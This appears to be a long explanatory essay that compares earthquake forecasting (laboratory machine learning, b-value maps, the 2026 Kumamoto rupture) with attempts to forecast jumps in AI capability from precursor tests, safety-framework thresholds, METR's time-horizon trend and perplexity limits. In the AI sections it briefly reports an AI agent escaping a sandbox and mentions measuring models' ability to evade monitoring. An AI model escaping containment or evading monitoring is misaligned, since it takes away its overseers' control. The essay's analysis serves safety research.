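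By 2026 the two-hour acceleration remained unconfirmed, and shared noise seemed the more likely explanation for most of it. Even if it is real, it cannot yet be used to issue warnings. Bletery and Nocquet say they cannot detect it before individual earthquakes, and the calculation requires knowing the location and direction of the coming rupture. Paul Segall of Stanford University told Owen that detecting precursors would be hard, if not impossible, without precise instruments very close to where the rupture starts. Parkfield had such instruments in 2004, and their data put far tighter limits on any early slip.

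### Earthquakes in the laboratory

Researchers can predict slips on laboratory faults. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (2017), Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues squeezed a layer of glass beads between steel plates to represent the crushed rock inside a fault. A machine pushed the plates sideways, and a sensor recorded the sound as the layer repeatedly stuck and slipped.

*Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning* (2020) explains that the beads emit small bursts of sound before they slip, and that these become more frequent as the slip approaches. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues divided the recording into short windows and calculated statistics for each, such as how much the signal varied. They trained an algorithm on one part of the experiment to relate these statistics to the time remaining before the next slip. It could then estimate that time from a single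 window in another part of the experiment, even long before the slip.

Other groups repeated and extended the result. According to *Acoustic Energy Release During the Laboratory Seismic Cycle*, similar methods can also estimate the stress on the fault and sometimes the size of the coming slip. *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to predict the time of the next slip. One later analysis of the competition data, *Machine Learning Modelling and Feature Engineering in Seismology Experiment*, started with 48 statistics and found that the best combination used ten.

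This is real prediction, and it avoids the main weakness of most precursor studies. The recording is continuous, so it includes all the times when no slip is near, and the algorithm has to give an answer for those too. The result also shows that a fault can give off information about its approach to failure. The difficulty is that natural faults lack most of the conditions that make this possible:

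- **Repetition.** The laboratory fault slips many times in one experiment, so the algorithm sees many complete cycles. Parkfield has had seven earthquakes since 1857, and only the last has good records from close to the fault.
- **Distance.** The laboratory sensor is centimetres from the fault. A seismometer may be more than ten kilometres from where a rupture starts, and traffic, wind and waves may drown out any creaking.
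- **Simplicity.** The beads are nearly uniform and the machine pushes at a controlled rate. Natural faults have bends, branches, varied rock and neighbours that add or remove stress.

*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* calls the step from laboratory to natural faults the biggest problem, and notes that even some laboratory failures have no recognisable foreshocks. Training on simulated faults could help make up for the lack of data. *Predicting Fault Slip via Transfer Learning* (2021) used this approach successfully, but only to predict slip on laboratory faults. Similar methods have had some success in describing slow slip on natural faults, where the cycle can repeat every year or so.

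Machine learning has helped seismologists much more with detecting earthquakes than with forecasting them. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) reports that the new catalogues contain up to ten times as many earthquakes. It also notes that a simple model with two parameters matched the accuracy of a well-known deep-learning forecast of where aftershocks would occur. Because that forecast concerned aftershock locations, the result does not count against the laboratory work, but it is a good reason to test any complicated method against a simple one.

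### Background noise and slow slip

Shakibay Senobari (2025), in *Remotely sensing stress evolution in solids*, tried to carry the laboratory findings over to natural faults with a simpler measure. The ground is never completely still, and stress may alter how rock transmits its faint vibrations. The method compares the energy $P$ of the vibrations at one frequency $f$ with the energy at a slightly higher one:

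$$\log\frac{P(f)}{P(f+\Delta f)}$$

The ratio stays the same if a storm makes both frequencies twice as strong, but it changes if the rock begins to absorb one frequency more than the other. In laboratory recordings, the ratio rose and fell with the stress on the fault. It also followed the cycle at the Hawaiian volcano Kīlauea, whose summit collapsed more than 60 times in 2018. Both results are fairly convincing because the pattern repeats.

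The evidence for large earthquakes is much weaker. Shakibay Senobari looked back at eight, including Tohoku, and found unusual changes before all of them. But the changes began from hours to months beforehand, and some were increases and others decreases. Only about half of the 14 stations examined in one Japanese network showed a clear change before Tohoku, and the evidence for the 2010 earthquake in Chile came from a single station.

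The method can also produce about 450 curves for one station, from up to 150 frequencies and three directions of movement. The main figure shows the direction with the most visible anomaly. If each curve covers 30 days and has 240 independent values, the last value has a 2 in 240 chance of being the highest or lowest, so nearly four of the 450 curves should end on an extreme by luck. Curves that drift slowly will end on an extreme more often.

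Shakibay Senobari, who has applied for a patent on the method, does not claim to have found a signal suitable for prediction and calls for systematic tests. An obvious test would be to run the same search on many ordinary months. Researchers have already tested clustering models much more stringently. Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* (2026) reports that 27 models automatically produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for California over more than a decade. Researchers compared the forecasts with almost 600 earthquakes and concluded that such models can reliably describe the pattern of the next day's activity.

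A new catalogue from Parkfield provides some of the records from ordinary days that precursor research needs. Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026), in *Slow slip modulates low-frequency seismicity on the Parkfield segment*, used deep learning to find brief episodes of slow slip in strainmeter records. The algorithm grouped similar signals without using a list of earthquakes, so it was not searching for precursors of a known event. Some episodes appeared on as many as three strainmeters, and data from a nearby creepmeter supported the findings.

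Faint, low-frequency earthquakes became more common after these episodes, which suggests that slow slip adds stress to nearby parts of the fault. This supports the physical idea behind many precursor claims. But slow slip is also part of the fault's ordinary behaviour, so treating every episode as a warning would raise many false alarms.

### Maps of low b-values

A map of b-values is meant to do less than the "traffic light". It shows where a fault may be highly stressed and therefore most likely to break eventually.

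Stefan Wiemer and Max Wyss published a map of fault stress at Parkfield in 1997. It marked a patch of low b-values beneath Middle Mountain as highly stressed. A later study, which a journal accepted 19 days before the 2004 earthquake, found that the pattern had been stable for 35 years. After the earthquake, researchers found that the areas of low b-value on the map contained 99% of the slip.

This is one of the better results in the field, because the map existed seven years before the earthquake. But the 99% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how much of the fault the map had marked. Seismologists also expected the stretch that broke in 1966 to break again. The map did not show where the rupture would begin, and its makers were surprised when the rupture started at the southern end.

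In *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin*, Nanjo, Rundle and colleagues (2026) claim to have filled that gap. The 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes broke the Futagawa fault zone and the northern part of the neighbouring Hinagu fault zone, which is about 80 kilometres long. In 2019 Nanjo and four colleagues divided the two zones into nine regions and compared b-values before and after the earthquakes.

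The b-value had risen in eight of the nine regions, as expected if the earthquakes had relieved the stress, but it had fallen by 0.11 in the central part of the Hinagu zone. By their test, the chance of so large a difference without a real change was about 0.2%. Even allowing for nine regions, the chance was less than 2%. Two other findings pointed to the same area. Aftershocks there were dying away at a rate that suggested steady or rising stress, and in a model of the slow slip after 2016, the slip stopped nearby.

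They published the region as a box on a map, named it the most likely starting point for a future rupture, and announced the result at a press conference in Kumamoto in September 2019. On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake began at the edge of the box, and much of the largest slip crossed it.

The case is stronger still because the official assessment had rated the southern part of the fault more likely to break within 30 years, giving it a chance of up to 16%, compared with up to 6% for the central part. The b-value in the central region also stayed low from 2019 until the earthquake and rose afterwards, as the stress explanation predicts. Nanjo and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has correctly named the starting point of a large earthquake in print beforehand. Bakun and Lindh had named a starting point at Parkfield, but the 2004 earthquake started about 20 kilometres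 away.

### How surprising was the match?

The earthquake's epicentre was 2.9 kilometres north of the box, so strictly it was a miss. This is a small error for a map that calculated each b-value from earthquakes up to 5 kilometres away, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss the claim because of it. But anyone who counts a near miss as a success must also count near misses when estimating how likely a success was by chance.

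The coordinates in the paper allow a rough estimate of the chance that a rupture starting at a random point on the Hinagu zone would match. The line that Nanjo and colleagues drew along the fault passes through the box for about 10 kilometres and stays within 2.9 kilometres of it for about 18. The table gives the chance under several assumptions. The section lengths are approximate.

| What counts as a match | Stretch of fault | Chance by luck |
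|---|---|---|
| Start inside the box (this one did not) | 10 of 80 km | 12% |
| Start within 2.9 km of the box | 18 of 80 km | 23% |
| Start within 5 km of the box | 23 of 80 km | 29% |
| Within 2.9 km, leaving out the part that broke in 2016 | 18 of 65 km | 28% |
| The same, but weighting the other two parts by their official probabilities | – | about 12% |

A match therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of happening by luck, or one in eight using the official probabilities. If a sound method would always succeed, a match at one in four multiplies the odds that the method is sound by four. This is useful but modest evidence for a method with few other tests of this kind.

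Nanjo and colleagues also argue that the rupture began inside the zone of low b-values at a depth of 16 kilometres. They used the same earthquake catalogue as in 2019 and nearly the same procedure, so they had little room to adjust the result. But they drew this vertical section after they knew where the earthquake had started, so although it helps explain the near miss, it can't count as a second successful prediction.

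A simpler rule might have worked as well. An earthquake adds stress near the ends of its rupture, so a seismologist without a b-value map could reasonably have guessed that the next one would start close to where the 2016 slip stopped, which is the same part of the fault highlighted on the map. To show that b-values add information beyond this rule, researchers would need cases in which the two methods disagree.

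The 2019 statement gave no date, and Nanjo and colleagues acknowledge that b-values cannot provide one. The earthquake came seven years later, but it could have come decades later without making the statement wrong. The statement would have failed if the next large rupture had started elsewhere on the fault. Nanjo and colleagues accept that one earthquake cannot show how well the method works, and want researchers to apply fixed rules to many faults and record the results in advance.

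They have already named the next place, a bend in the Hinagu fault near the southern end of the 2026 rupture, where b-values have been low since 2000. A rupture could spread from there southwest under the Yatsushiro Sea, where they calculate that the 2026 earthquake increased the stress. This is a useful public record, but success there would be hard to interpret because the bend is also close to where the last rupture stopped and borders the part of the fault that the official assessment had already given the highest probability.

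## 2022 to 2026: whether jumps in AI capability have been visible in advance

Many people who work on AI safety expect measurable partial abilities to appear before dangerous ones, much as seismologists once expected measurable changes before large earthquakes. The main AI developers rely on this expectation in their safety rules. Some abilities have followed a visible trend since 2022, but forecasters often misjudged its pace, and researchers found several of the clearest early signs of jumps only after they knew the jumps had happened.

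### Warning thresholds in safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model comes close to having them. These abilities typically include helping a novice make a biological weapon and doing AI research without human help. A company that waited for a model to show such an ability in full would already have built a dangerous model that someone could steal or misuse. So the companies use precursor tasks, which are easier tests meant to show that a model is nearing the ability, and they set the threshold for adding safeguards below the full ability.

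The first versions of the frameworks scheduled tests by effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. In September 2023, Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase. OpenAI planned that December to test after every doubling, and Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 for every sixfold increase. Anthropic also wanted a buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. Testing at every fourfold increase should put at least one test inside that buffer.

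The schedule works only if partial ability appears early enough. If a model can go from failing the precursor tasks to having the dangerous ability within a threefold increase, a company could train a dangerous model between tests. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, but any alarm set below the dangerous level depends on the same assumption. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists better predictors of such abilities among its research aims in its *Progress Report* (2025), which suggests it was not satisfied with the existing ones.

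Companies also react to events for which no one had set a threshold. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The argument over whether AI abilities appear suddenly began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities" of language models. They meant abilities that only larger models have and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, and accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

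In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Suppose a task has $k$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of full success is

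$$P = p^k$$

For ten steps this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task with ten independent steps, full success rises from 3% to 60% when $p$, the success rate per step, rises from 70% to 95%. At 50% per step, a hundred attempts would produce no full success about nine times in ten. An evaluator who recorded only full successes would therefore see almost nothing for several generations of models and then a jump. Scoring every step would have shown the improvement from the start.

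Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became much smoother, and when they used more test questions, the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced "emergence" in image-recognition networks simply by choosing a harsh scoring method.

This is a good argument for precursor tasks, because it shows that a sudden rise in the final result can hide steady progress. It is much less useful for predicting when the rise will come. On a ten-step task, someone who forecasts 90% success per step when the true rate is 95% will expect 35% success overall and see 60%. The evaluator also has to know the steps in advance. For many dangers, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, since a cyberattack that fails at the last step may do no harm.

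In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found jumps that remained even when they used smoother scores. They compared language models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success predicting abilities the same year. They gave extra training on a task to models that could not yet do it, which made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training and extrapolating to none at all, they could predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is about as far ahead as Anthropic's original schedule required. However, the larger models already existed, and the tasks were standard tests with plenty of training examples.

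In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues showed that luck can also create a jump. They trained many copies of small models from different random starting points, and found sizes at which some copies learned a task but others didn't. The share of copies that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one copy of each size could see a sudden jump. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it would not know how close its previous model had come to learning the task.

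Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed how well simple trends predict performance on particular tasks. The trends fitted closely in only 39% of the cases they examined. In the others, performance could level off, get worse with scale or rise abruptly, and small changes to the experiment could change the pattern.

### Hidden progress in small networks

Some of the best evidence that sudden learning can have a gradual cause comes from networks small enough to analyse in detail. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic. A network soon memorised all its training sums but could not do new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a change the researchers called grokking.

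Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what was happening inside one such network. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the total starts again from zero at 113, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and to combine them using a formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ is a frequency that sets how far around the circle each number goes. A full turn brings the total back to zero. The network used five frequencies.

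Nanda and colleagues then measured how well copies of the network saved during training did with only the five important frequencies, and how much worse they did without them. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, both measures showed the new method taking shape, while the network still failed at new sums. Its accuracy on them jumped over the next few thousand passes, as it shed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

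This jump followed a long, measurable build-up, but the researchers identified that build-up only afterwards because they needed the fully trained network to learn which frequencies mattered. A network with a different random start may use other frequencies. The researchers acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would occur.

Boaz Barak and colleagues relied less on hindsight in 2022. They trained networks to find which few digits in a long string determined the answer. Theory implied that training should slowly strengthen the right connections while accuracy stayed at chance, and the largest change in any connection did grow steadily before accuracy jumped. In 2023, Pascal Notsawo and colleagues reported that wobbles in the first few passes of training could indicate whether a network would grok much later. This is closer to a real forecast, although it concerns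 the same simple kind of arithmetic.

An early sign can also be too abrupt to give much notice. Angelica Chen and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, and found that parts of the network suddenly began to track grammatical relations between words. Its scores on grammar tests rose sharply soon afterwards. Suppressing the first change also impaired the second, which is good evidence that the two were connected. But someone watching for the first change would have had to check often and know what to look for.

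### The task-length trend

For whole AI systems, the most influential trend is METR's time horizon, published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on software tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then fitted a curve for the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Based on the most recent models, the doubling time might have fallen to about four months.

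A steady trend of this kind can still look like a jump to someone interested in one task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results roughly fit a simpler model, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. Its chance of success is then $2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the AI's time horizon. On an eight-hour task, three doublings of the horizon, from one hour to eight, would raise the success rate from 0.4% to 50%.

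The next table extends both doubling times from the one-hour result and compares them with METR's later measurements.

| Model | Horizon at a seven-month doubling | Horizon at a four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | 14.5 hours |

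Forecasts based on the longer trend predicted these models too late. A speaker in *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extrapolated the seven-month doubling and predicted that in early 2027 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full day. By METR's central estimate, they reached that level about a year earlier.

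The faster trend predicted time horizons well until the last model, whose horizon METR estimated at between 6 and 98 hours. That range spans four doublings and includes the faster trend's figure. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, so its measurements became less reliable when the horizon reached a full day.

This is still a better record than most precursor claims have. METR published its method and data before the later models existed, and the rise continued. But the same data supported two doubling times, and forecasts based on them differed by more than a factor of two within a year.

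### A forecast that changed within three months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used METR's trend to estimate when AI will take over software and research work. In the group's best-known publication, the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

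Since then the group has published regular updates, so readers can check its record. In these forecasts, an "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | What it said |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
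| April 2026 | The same median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the April change partly because METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than the 5.5 the group had assumed. By August the group was less satisfied with the horizon as a measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added other methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and said they felt somewhat more confident.

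In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. The estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

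An outcome with a 4% chance will sometimes happen, so one surprise can't show that the model was badly wrong. The measurement is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI's share were still 80%, its contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and a result at the low end may not have been very surprising. But Lifland and colleagues treated the result as a failure of their model and looked for the cause, though they reached no firm conclusion.

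Some of the missing evidence already existed inside the companies. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says Anthropic reported in September that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Over the summer, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Outside forecasters saw these figures only after the August update, so the acceleration was probably easier to see from inside.

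The new forecasts rely on the continuation of several trends that are only months old. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher, while one based on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Others draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

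### Mathematics: many steps and a surprising speed

Mathematics is probably the best example of a jump with visible steps before it. By Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved hardly any problems in a high-school competition in 2024, but AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In early 2026 AI was solving some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though possibly ones that few people had attempted. Later that year OpenAI announced that its agents had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

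Each step in AI's progress toward solving a famous problem was public when it happened, but forecasters repeatedly expected the next step to take longer. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a test made from competition problems, would be about 13% in mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%.

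Some abilities also arrived in a different order than people expected. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Anyone who had treated inventing new theories as a precursor task for solving famous problems would have had no warning. Epoch AI, a research group, had launched a test made of unsolved research problems, and shortly afterward interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt about whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. The test was a more sensible precursor task because it measured the ability directly on problems of varying difficulty.

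Patel now treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. His main reason is that AI research, like proving theorems, rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas. This is plausible for improvements that a quick experiment can confirm, but less convincing for ideas that need a large training run to test, which costs much more than having an AI check thousands of proofs.

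### Perplexity as a yardstick for slowing down

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single measure that companies could use to set shared limits on AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the pretraining loss, the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

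Here $x_i$ is a piece of text about the size of a short word, $N$ is the number of pieces, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct piece based on the earlier ones. Perplexity is $e^L$, and OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is $L$. A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 47%.

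Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to pass a given perplexity score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure is attractive because it stays useful longer than ordinary tests, and Pachocki links it to particular abilities. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026).

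| Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Expert-level cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Unspecified "further transformative capabilities" |

Only the last row is about the future, and it includes no specific ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. If that is right, a company could know exactly how its next model would score without knowing what the model could do.

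The measure would not have tracked recent progress either. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became far more capable. The scores then improved quickly during 2026, which someone extending the nearly flat line at the end of 2025 would also have missed. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test text that its models had not already seen.

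Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But companies then train their models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and behaving well, and the loss does not reflect this stage.

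Kaplan's best evidence uses OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their losses alongside Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, yet it scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A limit on loss would therefore be least informative about how capable a model might turn out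 to be, which is what matters most for safety rules.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains two other objections from Kaplan. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. It could also respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will learn unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

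Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (52%, with a margin of 35 to 75%). A limit on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, and those companies would have a strong incentive to improve the other stages of training if pretraining were capped.

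OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits on 30 November, but Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Kaplan would keep publishing loss figures and add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, because outsiders can't test unreleased models. The third measure would have helped the AI Futures Project's forecasters in August, when they gave very little chance to the acceleration METR estimated in November.

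## Applying the tests of seismology to AI warning signs

Even if companies published every figure Kaplan asks for, researchers would still have to work out which changes in those figures come before a jump in capability, and how often the same changes occur without a jump following. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) compares early indicators to weather lore and complains, as a seismologist might, that AI researchers have proposed plenty of them but have not scored them as forecasts. The parallels with earthquakes below are inferences from the two records, not arguments taken from AI researchers or seismologists.

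### Mistakes that carry over

AI researchers can choose the signal after the event as easily as seismologists can. A company may run hundreds of tests on each model, and after a jump in capability, some of the scores will turn out to have risen beforehand. Researchers can also choose the scoring method after the event. Google DeepMind's researchers generally expect smooth progress, but they concede in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the focus on smoother scores may be hindsight bias, because people find the smooth score only after seeing a jump on the natural one.

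One of Howe's promising signals failed in this way. On existing training runs of small networks, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before the networks abruptly learned to generalise. But on new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it raised false alarms. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training rather than the approaching ability to generalise.

Even the date of the event can depend on hindsight. Howe at first dated an ability's arrival to when its score reached half the highest value in that run. Nobody knows the highest value until the run is over, and in one case a late outlier spoiled the definition. Seismologists have the same problem with foreshocks, which they can identify only after a larger earthquake follows.

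Leaving out data can make a forecast look too precise. At Parkfield, dropping the 1934 earthquake cut the margin of error from about 17 years to about 5. Extending METR's time-horizon trend involves a similar choice about how many older models to include. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the seven-month doubling time fitted with older models reaches tasks of one working month (about 167 hours) in mid-2029, while the four-month doubling time fitted to recent models reaches them in the summer of 2027. Relying on recent models is defensible and has worked better so far. But a margin of error of a few months around either date would be too narrow, because the choice of data alone moves the date by nearly two years.

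Parkfield's planners set some alert thresholds by how rare a signal was, without knowing how often an earthquake would follow. Google DeepMind's safety framework also has "alert thresholds", meant to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the framework relies on a "safety buffer" without describing it. Without that description, nobody outside the company can say how often an alert should prove right, or how often a dangerous ability should arrive without one. The paper also warns against waiting until someone notices a jump to test more often, since the jump may by then be too large for the safeguards.

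The official who reassured L'Aquila treated the lack of a clear warning as safety. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it took a model's failure on a test as proof that the model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but never the maximum. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

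People can also read too much into false alarms. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, and then against each higher dose. The doctor will be wrong every time until the dose that does harm. This is a good point, but how much the false alarms should count against the doctor depends on what the doctor claimed. If the doctor gave each dose a 10% chance of causing harm, five safe doses in a row would happen 59% of the time and would not refute that estimate. If the doctor said each time that harm was nearly certain, the patient would be right to stop listening, though not to assume that the next dose is safe.

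### Scoring an alarm over twelve releases

Suppose a company releases twelve models, and three of them are jumps by a definition it fixed beforehand. A precursor task raises an alarm before two of the jumps and before five of the other nine releases. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 4 |

Someone who looked only at the jumps would report that the alarm caught two out of three. But it went off before seven of the twelve releases, so the probability gain is

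$$G = \frac{2/3}{7/12} \approx 1.14$$

The alarm raises the probability of a jump only from 25% to 29%. Seven of the twelve releases chosen at random would include at least two of the jumps 64% of the time. The absence of an alarm means little either, because one in five of the releases without an alarm was a jump.

The company should probably ignore this alarm. Almost any precaution that is worth taking at 29% is also worth taking at 25%, so the company might as well take it at every release. Strict building codes similarly protect people whether or not anyone has issued a warning.

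What if the alarm had caught all three jumps? An alarm with a true hit rate of $h$ catches three out of three with probability $h^3$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$h = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

Three hits out of three are still compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 37%, the one-sided 95% lower limit. The alarm would have to catch 14 jumps in a row to show, by the same standard, that its hit rate is above 80%. At three jumps in every twelve releases, that would take 56 releases.

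False alarms matter just as much. If the warning sign caught all three jumps but still gave five false alarms, a random choice of eight releases would match it 25% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only with two or fewer false alarms. All these figures treat the releases as independent, but successive models from one company share data and methods, so the real evidence would be weaker.

### The case that AI warnings will work better

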